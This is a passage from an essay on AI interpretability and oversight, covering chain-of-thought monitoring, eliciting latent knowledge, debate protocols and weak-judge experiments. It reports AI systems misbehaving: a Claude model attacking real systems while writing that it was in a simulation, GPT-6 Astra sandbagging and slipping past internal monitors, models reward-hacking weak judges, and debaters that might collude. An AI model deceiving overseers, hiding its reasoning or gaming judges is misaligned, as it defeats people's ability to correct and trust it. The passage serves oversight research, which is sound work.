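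The study also suggests that people can learn a concept that nobody can put into words. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Their best label for one was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find a move. The grandmasters learned from examples instead, much as people learn to recognise a face they couldn't describe.

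An astronomer could try the same thing with a classifier that sorts galaxies by an unfamiliar feature. She could study galaxies that score high and low, then sort new ones herself and check how often she agrees with the network. But while a chess player can see that AlphaZero's move was good by playing on, the astronomer might learn to sort galaxies exactly as the network does and still not know whether the distinction matters to astronomy.

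### Explanations added afterwards

Another approach describes the network's behaviour without examining its inside. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and wants to explain its decisions. An analyst runs 10,000 applications through the network and records each decision. She then trains a much simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to predict what the network decided, rather than whether the applicants repaid. The first rule might be "refuse anyone who missed two payments last year". She tests the rules on new applications by counting how often they agree with the network.

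Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the rules agreed with the network on every possible application, the bank could use the rules and wouldn't need the network. If they agree 90% of the time, the rules mispredict the network's decision for one applicant in ten, and they can hardly explain those decisions.

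Perfect agreement wouldn't be enough either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a model that uses race can predict the scores fairly well without working the way COMPAS does.

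Someone with access to COMPAS could test it by changing one fact about a person at a time. If changing only the person's race never changed the score, the program would not be using race directly, though it could still treat groups unequally through the other facts. This kind of test gives better evidence about faithfulness than a rate of agreement does, but outsiders could not easily run it because COMPAS is proprietary.

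Some explanations contain too little information to be wrong. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the picture the classifier used but not how it used them.

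Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Caruana's pneumonia model, which doctors could read and correct, also supports her view. Her case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns. Nobody has found a readable replacement for AlphaZero or a large language model, so people who want to use those systems can't simply take her advice.

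Rudin's argument works against anyone who claims to have reproduced the whole model in simple terms, but people often need much less. Scientists explain things with idealisations they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Rudin accepts that many of these methods usefully summarise a model's predictions, and objects mainly to calling the summaries explanations.

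The pneumonia project shows that an imperfect summary can be useful. The asthma rule came from a separate model, so it was not a faithful account of the neural network, but it still gave the doctors reason to distrust the network. The absence of a similar rule about pregnancy would not have shown that the network handled pregnancy safely. Rough explanations are therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. The bank's analyst may also have no idea which applicants her rules get wrong, whereas an engineer knows roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, for instance at very high pressure.

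A statement about a single decision can even be exactly true. The bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £2,000 less. It can check this by running the network again with that one change. Rudin's argument doesn't apply here, because nobody could replace the network with one fact about one applicant. For the same reason, the statement tells the bank very little about how the network treats anyone else. (Whether it gives the applicant everything she is owed is a separate question.)

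Rudin also argues that people cannot trust a model if they cannot trust its explanation, but this goes too far. The Swedish breast-screening trial gave hospitals good reason to use Transpara without any explanation of its scores. A bad explanation removes only one possible reason for trusting a system. If an explanation is convincing, people may trust a system that they should have tested.

### The reasoning a model writes down

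Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to remove the need for a separate explanation. This text, called the chain of thought, is also part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model produces text one piece at a time and uses everything it has written so far as input for the next piece. According to work described in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model has to use its chain of thought when a task is difficult enough, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. On an easy task, the model may not need the text, and then the text could contain almost anything.

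A chain of thought is faithful if it states what influenced the answer. People have to test this by experiment, because they can't tell from reading the text. For example, researchers can add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought is not faithful.

Anthropic used a test of this kind in a 2026 investigation described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026). It had told several Claude models that they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access to real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, as it should have if the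 model was attacking them because it mistook them for fake ones. Anthropic revised its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed only from what it had written. When researchers looked inside the models, they also found weak evidence that some of these statements were more confident than the models' internal states, or inconsistent with them.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss other experiments, with mixed results. Researchers can sometimes detect from a model's internal numbers that it distinguishes a test from real use, even when its chain of thought gives little sign of this. But in tests for covert misbehaviour, removing the passages in which a model reasons that it is being tested can make it misbehave more, so those passages evidently affect what it does. A chain of thought can therefore influence a model's behaviour while leaving out other influences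 on it.

People who want to catch misbehaviour may not need chains of thought to be fully faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls the ability to monitor chains of thought "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect what a model is doing and why. If a model has to write out its plan to steal data, a monitor can catch it even if the text is wrong about many other things.

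The opportunity is fragile because models may stop reasoning in readable text. Developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training. For example, if they penalise chains of thought that look bad, a model may learn to leave its plans out of the text but still carry them out. Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Training a model to write solutions that people can check doesn't remove this problem, because a clear solution doesn't have to show how the model found it.

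Researchers need to measure monitorability to know whether they are losing it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model rates the text, so the ratings are easy to repeat for every new system. But a chain of thought could score well on both measures and still be unfaithful, if it gives sound reasoning that the model didn't use to reach its answer. The paper also suggests studying whether AI monitors can understand chains of thought that people can't. If they can, people would be relying on one AI system's account of another's reasoning.

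In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and the text is less likely to contain anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and on some sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had helped write the 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring fragile.

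These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitors, rather than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the idea that a model has to write more down when a task is hard. That is somewhat reassuring, but some dangerous tasks may be easy for a model, and tasks tend to get easier as models improve.

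OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may have misbehaved less, but if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was no longer detected. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own text, such as a record of the files it opened, would help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI concludes that people need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

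People should probably treat a chain of thought much as the doctors treated the rule about asthma. Finding a plan to cheat gives them good reason to intervene, but they learn less from finding nothing suspicious, and the results for Astra suggest that they learn even less from it now than they used to.

### Whether some concepts cannot be translated

Everything so far assumes that a translation exists, even if it is hard to find. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Their main argument for taking this possibility seriously begins with a count.

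At any moment, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Any distinction between states, such as whether the network is representing Paris, divides them into those that have the property and those that don't. A description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. We could put all descriptions into one numbered list, starting with the shortest and going alphabetically within each length. But if there are infinitely many states, no numbered list can include every set of them, so some distinctions have no description.

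An argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor shows why some distinctions have no finite description. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of all sets of states. We can go through an endless sequence of states and build a new set that includes state 1 exactly when set 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when set 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so the list is incomplete. Finite descriptions can all be put on a numbered list, so they cannot cover every set.

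Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the problem then becomes the length of the description. There are 2^*N* ways to divide *N* states into two groups. We could describe any division by listing the states in one group, but the list might be extremely long. For example, a network with 300 units that are each either on or off has 2^300 states, or about 10^90. There are far fewer short descriptions than divisions, so nearly all divisions of these states would take about 10^90 bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

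The argument shows that there are far more possible distinctions than people could ever describe, but not that a trained model uses any of the indescribable ones. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the possible distinctions are arbitrary and irrelevant to how the network works, and they regard it as an open empirical question whether models use any that people cannot interpret.

The counting argument seems to give almost no support to the idea that models draw distinctions people cannot describe. Even a network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, fits in a file of about 10^13 bits. Anyone with that file could in principle calculate how the network would treat any internal state, so the file, together with a note on which calculation to run, describes every distinction the network draws. No such network could therefore use a distinction that takes 10^90 bits to describe.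 The same counting also applies to the weather. People can talk about rain even though there are vastly more ways to divide up the possible states of the atmosphere than anyone could describe.

A file of a trillion numbers is not a translation into human terms. A defender of xeno-representations could drop the counting argument and claim only that some distinctions a model uses have no short description in human concepts. This claim is much more plausible, but researchers would have to find examples, because the counting argument doesn't provide any.

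Pierucci and colleagues' more useful idea is to separate locating a representation from saying what it means. Researchers can find a pattern inside a network, show that it recurs in certain contexts, and strengthen or suppress it to see how the model's behaviour changes, all without knowing what the pattern stands for. Candidates for xeno-representations would be patterns that recur reliably and affect what the model does, but for which every proposed interpretation is weak or unstable.

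People could use a pattern they had located even if they did not know what it meant. If it reliably appeared before a model took harmful actions, they could set an alarm to go off whenever it appeared. They would then be relying on a record of results, as doctors did with metformin, and would have little idea when the pattern might stop predicting harm.

The paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts in networks because that is what they have looked for. Many methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "deception", and search for a match. This is a fair warning against concluding that networks contain only familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from AlphaZero's play rather than from human labels. But they kept only the concepts they could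 teach to another network, so their study can't show how common unteachable ones are.

It would also be hard to show that a concept could not be translated, rather than that nobody had translated it yet. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write about concepts that people do not have and sometimes about concepts that people could not have. The grandmasters seem to have lacked some of AlphaZero's concepts at first and learned at least part of them in one short study.

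Even if an exact translation is impossible, an approximate one may be good enough. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. An English speaker who translates one of them as "light blue" may draw the line in a slightly different place but can still buy the right paint. They also imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising turn in a piece of music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Something that overturns an expectation" might describe this pattern only roughly, but that could be enough for many purposes, such as predicting roughly when the pattern will appear.

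How much the gaps in an approximate account of a model's concepts matter depends on whether anything exploits them. In Conitzer's example, the ants could safely approve of dead anteaters until the humans started breeding anteaters to kill. An approximate account may be adequate for predicting a model's ordinary behaviour, but it is much less safe as a target, because a system that searches for whatever people will approve of is likely to find the cases where the account is wrong.

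## Judging plans that can be neither tested nor checked directly

Suppose a fungus threatens wheat harvests on several continents, and an AI system proposes releasing an engineered bacterium that spreads through the soil and destroys the fungus. Nobody could recall the bacterium afterwards, so the release itself would be the first full trial. Greenhouse experiments would help, but no greenhouse contains every soil and species the bacterium would reach. A proof assistant can't prove the plan safe, because nobody can formally define a healthy ecosystem. Ecologists could read the plan, but it depends on interactions among more organisms than they can track.

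People could refuse any plan like this, and that would often be wise. But if the harvests are failing, refusing is dangerous too, so it matters whether they could ever have good reason to accept one.

### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal aims

Two systems with different aims could have the same excellent record with plans that people could judge. Suppose one aims at good harvests and the other at results that people approve of. As long as people can tell a good harvest from a bad one, both systems do the same things. They differ only when a plan would look good but turn out badly.

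Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows what the record is worth here:

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if the system serves people ÷ chance of the record if it has other aims)

If both systems would certainly have produced the record, the fraction is 1. Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the system serves people should still give the same odds after a million good results.

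A system's good record on results that people can judge is evidence against other aims that would sometimes show in those results, but not against other aims that never would.

The second system may aim at approval without plotting anything, because its trainers taught it to do so by rewarding whatever they approved of. People have a similar problem with each other, since an embezzler may behave perfectly until he controls the accounts. But we know a lot about what people tend to want and how badly they keep secrets, and we have much less of this background knowledge about AI systems.

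### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault is full of machinery that its owners don't know how to operate. A network called the predictor takes the view from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. The people can't follow many of the action sequences, but they can see the diamond on its pedestal at the end of the video.

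An action sequence that keeps the diamond safe produces a camera image of the diamond in place, but so does one that lets a thief take it and makes the camera show an old image. Nothing makes the search favor the first. Installing more cameras might help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also think people are in a bad position if they have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

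They suggest asking the predictor instead. It could not calculate what a hacked camera would show unless its internal numbers somehow reflected the hacking. So the trainers add a second part, the reporter, which reads those numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in hard cases.

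The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people use phrases like "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching phrase. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

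| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera hides the theft | No | Yes |

Training uses only cases like the first two, so both reporters score equally well. If the trainers mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

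The three researchers, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), hoped for major progress within a year. When ARC invited others to suggest solutions, it admitted in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it didn't know how to do direct translation. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one idea that makes some progress. Two situations can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could rule out a pure human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers with something irrelevant, such as the voltage on a wire, and still give the answers people expect about the diamond. Five years on, nobody seems to have a training method that reliably produces the direct translator.

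Even a solution would have limits. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explains that the method should work when nobody could understand how the thief stole the diamond, as long as people can understand the outcome. Questions such as "Is the diamond gone?" and "Will wheat yields recover?" meet that condition. But "Will the soil be healthy in fifty years?" might not clearly correspond to anything in the predictor's numbers.

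### Setting one system against another

Another approach is to reward a second system for exposing what the first leaves out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is winning until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every possible holiday, because each debater has a reason to raise the best objection to the other's choice.

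Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they show it can hold even when an argument is far too long for the judge to read.

Suppose Alice claims that, according to a simulation, the bacterium will die out within 1,024 days. The simulation uses a fixed rule to calculate each day's amount from the previous day's. Bob says that Alice's final figure is wrong, so she has to state the figure for day 512. If Bob disputes that figure too, they turn to the first 512 days; if he accepts it, they turn to the last 512. Alice then states the figure for the middle of that period, and they continue halving it in the same way. After ten rounds, they agree about one day and disagree about the next, and the judge applies the rule once to see who is right.

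If Alice's final figure is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the simulation himself. If her figure is true, she can give true figures in every round, and Bob will have no error to expose. An argument of a million steps would need only 20 rounds. In theory, such debates can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take a computer an extremely long time to solve but only a moderate amount of memory.

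The judge has checked only that Alice ran the simulation correctly. Bob could separately challenge the claim that it resembles real soil. The method also needs a deterministic rule, since otherwise both debaters could calculate honestly and still get different figures.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won because he could work out which half contained the mistake. Debaters can't always do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

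For example, a number hundreds of digits long may be the product of two different large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the whole numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,024 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Both debaters know from the test that there is a false one, but neither knows which it is.

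If Bob has to choose a half in each round, he can only guess. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and even then the remaining range would be enormous, and they would have to keep dividing it. If he guesses wrong in any round, the debate ends with a true statement, and Alice wins although her claim was false.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because Bob could explain to the judge why nobody should expect him to find a factor. They were more worried about the physics debates. There, a dishonest debater could pick a claim that would support her answer and that, even if her answer was wrong, had perhaps an even chance of being true. She would defend that claim with another chosen the same way, and repeat this until she had a long argument that looked reasonable, without knowing herself where it failed.

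The judge can't just side with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument. Because almost every step in one of these *obfuscated arguments* is correct, the judge would have to inspect so many steps to tell it from a sound argument that the debate would no longer save any work.

Alice could argue for releasing the bacterium by listing 1,024 species and arguing that it will not harm any of them. Bob might have good general reasons to expect harm to at least one, perhaps because similar releases have usually gone wrong, but be unable to say which. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Experts are often right to be 90% confident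 because of long experience, even when they could not spell out their reasons in steps a layperson could check.

### Scoring doubts instead of objections

The debaters could write out their whole argument, so that Bob never has to guess where to look. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

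*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. She earns a reward only if she is right, and the reward grows with the size of Bob's error. A human judges the last round.

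In the prime number example, Bob can say that each range has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. These small probabilities add up to certainty that Alice's overall claim is false. To win, she would have to show that he is badly wrong about some range. But if she picks one without knowing where the factor is, it almost certainly contains none, and Bob's estimate is off by only 1/1,024. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because she knows no better than Bob where the flaw is.

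This creates a difficulty for an honest Alice, because a dishonest Bob could put the same small doubt on each of 1,024 sound steps and conclude that her argument fails. She can show that any one of these doubts is baseless, but she gains just as little by doing so. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

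Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to erase that majority, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 for this case. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,024 steps fails has a ρ of 1,024, so a doubt of one in a thousand about each step can make the whole argument worthless.

Dividing that argument in half ten times doesn't avoid the problem. Each division then has a ρ of 2, but the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρ^11, or about 1 in 2,000. To keep a dishonest Alice from getting as much, Bob has to estimate so precisely that, by the paper's formula, it would be less work for the debaters to write out all 1,024 steps. The protocol saves work mainly on arguments like the one about the drug, where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

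The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question, that the final human judgement is correct, and that training brings the systems close to their best strategies. Where stability fails, the protocol rejects sound arguments rather than accepting false ones. This is safer, but it might mean rejecting a plan that would have saved the harvest. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main proof that three of the authors found and fixed.

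### Training a model to be checkable

The protocols described so far add a second system to expose mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. Then they trained a larger model, the prover, to convince the verifier, rewarding it for doing so with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They repeated these two stages so that the verifier kept learning from the latest attempts to fool it.

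For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge correctly as training went on, even though only a small model had been checking them. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the model they started from but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy relative to the correctness-only prover a "legibility tax".

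Giving up some accuracy to make a plan easier to check may be worthwhile when people can carry it out only once. But this training relied on known answers to assign rewards, and nobody has such answers for releases of engineered bacteria. The sneaky prover is also a reason for caution, because the same model learned both to write clear solutions and to hide mistakes in them. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training continued.

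### How well weaker judges have done

Researchers can test these methods only on questions whose answers they know, using a judge who doesn't know the answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups did this with judges weaker than the systems they were judging.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving. They rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one for chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 out of 11. They also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages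 that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate does best, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing between two debaters at random. More encouragingly, better judges did better on most of the question sets, and more capable debaters did not become better at misleading them.

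Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the stronger model also argued for its solutions without a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

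The critic seemed to help when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and the stronger model 62.5%, so a critic can help even when it is much more capable than the judge. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and these judges could often test a criticism directly, for instance by trying an input on which the program was supposed to fail. Testing a criticism of the bacterium in a similar way might mean releasing it.

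Those experiments used models without training them further. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model against a weak judge for a long time. They rewarded the model for mathematical solutions that a smaller model accepted. The reward kept rising, but after a while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge with wrong answers. This is a small-scale version of the SmartVault problem, except that the researchers knew the right answers and could see the accuracy fall.

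They then had the same model play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more because people who train a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there.

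Debate did not work by itself, though. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. They mention a similar experiment by another group in which critics learned to exploit the judge and reward hacking got worse. The judge was also not very far behind the models it judged, since it could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

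*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment with 507 human judges. They chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. After a debate between two copies of the model, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

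The 16-point rise with debate is less impressive than it looks, because participants started below 50% and would have gained almost 9 points by tossing a coin. Still, those who read a debate ended up about 9 points ahead of those who heard only one side. When several people judged a debate by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

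A critic can help a weaker judge, sometimes a lot. But approval from a judge who is right 65% of the time is not enough to justify releasing a bacterium.

### What people have to trust instead

Someone can accept a plan because it survived a debate without understanding the plan, but they have to trust the debate and its rules. Whether Kenton's critics helped the judge or overwhelmed it depended on a word limit, and the researchers could tell only because they had the answers. When a plan can't be tested, people might not be able to tell a badly designed debate from a good one.

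People also have to trust the judge on whatever small question remains at the end. After ten rounds, that question is simple arithmetic in the debate about the simulation, but in one about soil ecology it might be whether one microbe would outcompete another, and the judge could be wrong about that or have no idea. If debaters can predict the judge's mistakes, they can steer the argument towards them. Having several judges helps only if they don't share weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

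Finally, the systems must be independent enough for one to expose the other. In Kenton's and Carro's experiments, the same model argued both sides. Two copies of a model may overlook the same danger, in which case neither would mention it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The scoring rules don't reward this within a debate, but two systems that both aim to get the bacterium released might pursue that goal at the expense of their scores.

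People could test a critic by hiding known flaws in other plans and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 out of 100, its failure to find one in the bacterium plan is some evidence that the plan is sound. But a critic that shared the planner's aims could report all the planted flaws and not report a real one, so its record would reveal no more about its aims than the planner's did. A critic from another developer, with different training data and nothing to gain from the release, would be less likely to share the planner's aims, though people would have to establish that from how its developers built it, not from how well it argued.

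## What explanation is owed to people affected by a decision

A doctor who uses a risk score has to decide whether to trust it. When a bank uses a score to assess a loan application, the bank makes that decision, but the applicant is affected by the result. If the score is accurate, the bank has a good reason to use it, but the applicant may still be unable to find out why she was refused or whether the refusal was a mistake.

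In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a system called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results when deciding whom to fire. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, recounts that the model was complex and proprietary, and that teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Even if the measure was accurate, a teacher rated as poor would not have learned from it how to improve, and could not have shown the mistake if the rating was wrong.

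### Explanations that help people plan and object

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. A proposed right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It also has to do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

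Vredenburgh calls the interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence an institution's rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this, because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. She thinks the interest is especially important where people are subject to power they can't realistically avoid. Many private firms have this kind of power, as the state does, since few people can do without a job.

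To plan, a person needs a causal explanation, which gives the relevant rule and what people like her generally have to do to satisfy it. To influence a rule or contest a decision, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it.

People affected by a decision may need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm was rejected for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the tests might discriminate against people like his son and filed a complaint. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family. If an employer tells one of them only that her credit score counted against her, she probably won't know that it used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy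 may be a poor one.

Vredenburgh asks for a high-level description of how inputs relate to outputs, provided by either the decision-maker or an expert whose help is free. This doesn't require a record of what happened inside a network. A high-level description is enough to reveal many mistakes. For example, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to detect people who had received too much in benefits, and it spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The system would have assumed that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported no income, and might have sent her a debt notice. Anyone who learns the averaging rule can see what is wrong with it without reading any code.

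A neural network may have no such rule to disclose. Vredenburgh suggests fitting a simpler model to it, but as Rudin pointed out, a simpler model will be wrong about some applicants. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's account, since she accepts that a false explanation can be useless or harmful to the person who acts on it.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. An explanation that helps people defend themselves has to be true and checkable by someone else. Cordasco and Véliz think this requirement conflicts with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people discover the right criteria as they go. For example, a laboratory choosing a new director may recognise an unusual talent that its criteria didn't mention. It might choose worse if it could act only on reasons that it could state and others could verify. They argue that AI systems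 face a similar trade-off. In their view, when people are entitled to a detailed explanation, it is for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

The objection seems right about the laboratory, but it is weaker when applied to a lender, which knows in advance that it wants to be repaid. Vredenburgh can also accept part of the objection, because she requires explanations only where the burden is tolerable and leaves open how far the right to an explanation extends in the labour market.

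### Explanations for the public

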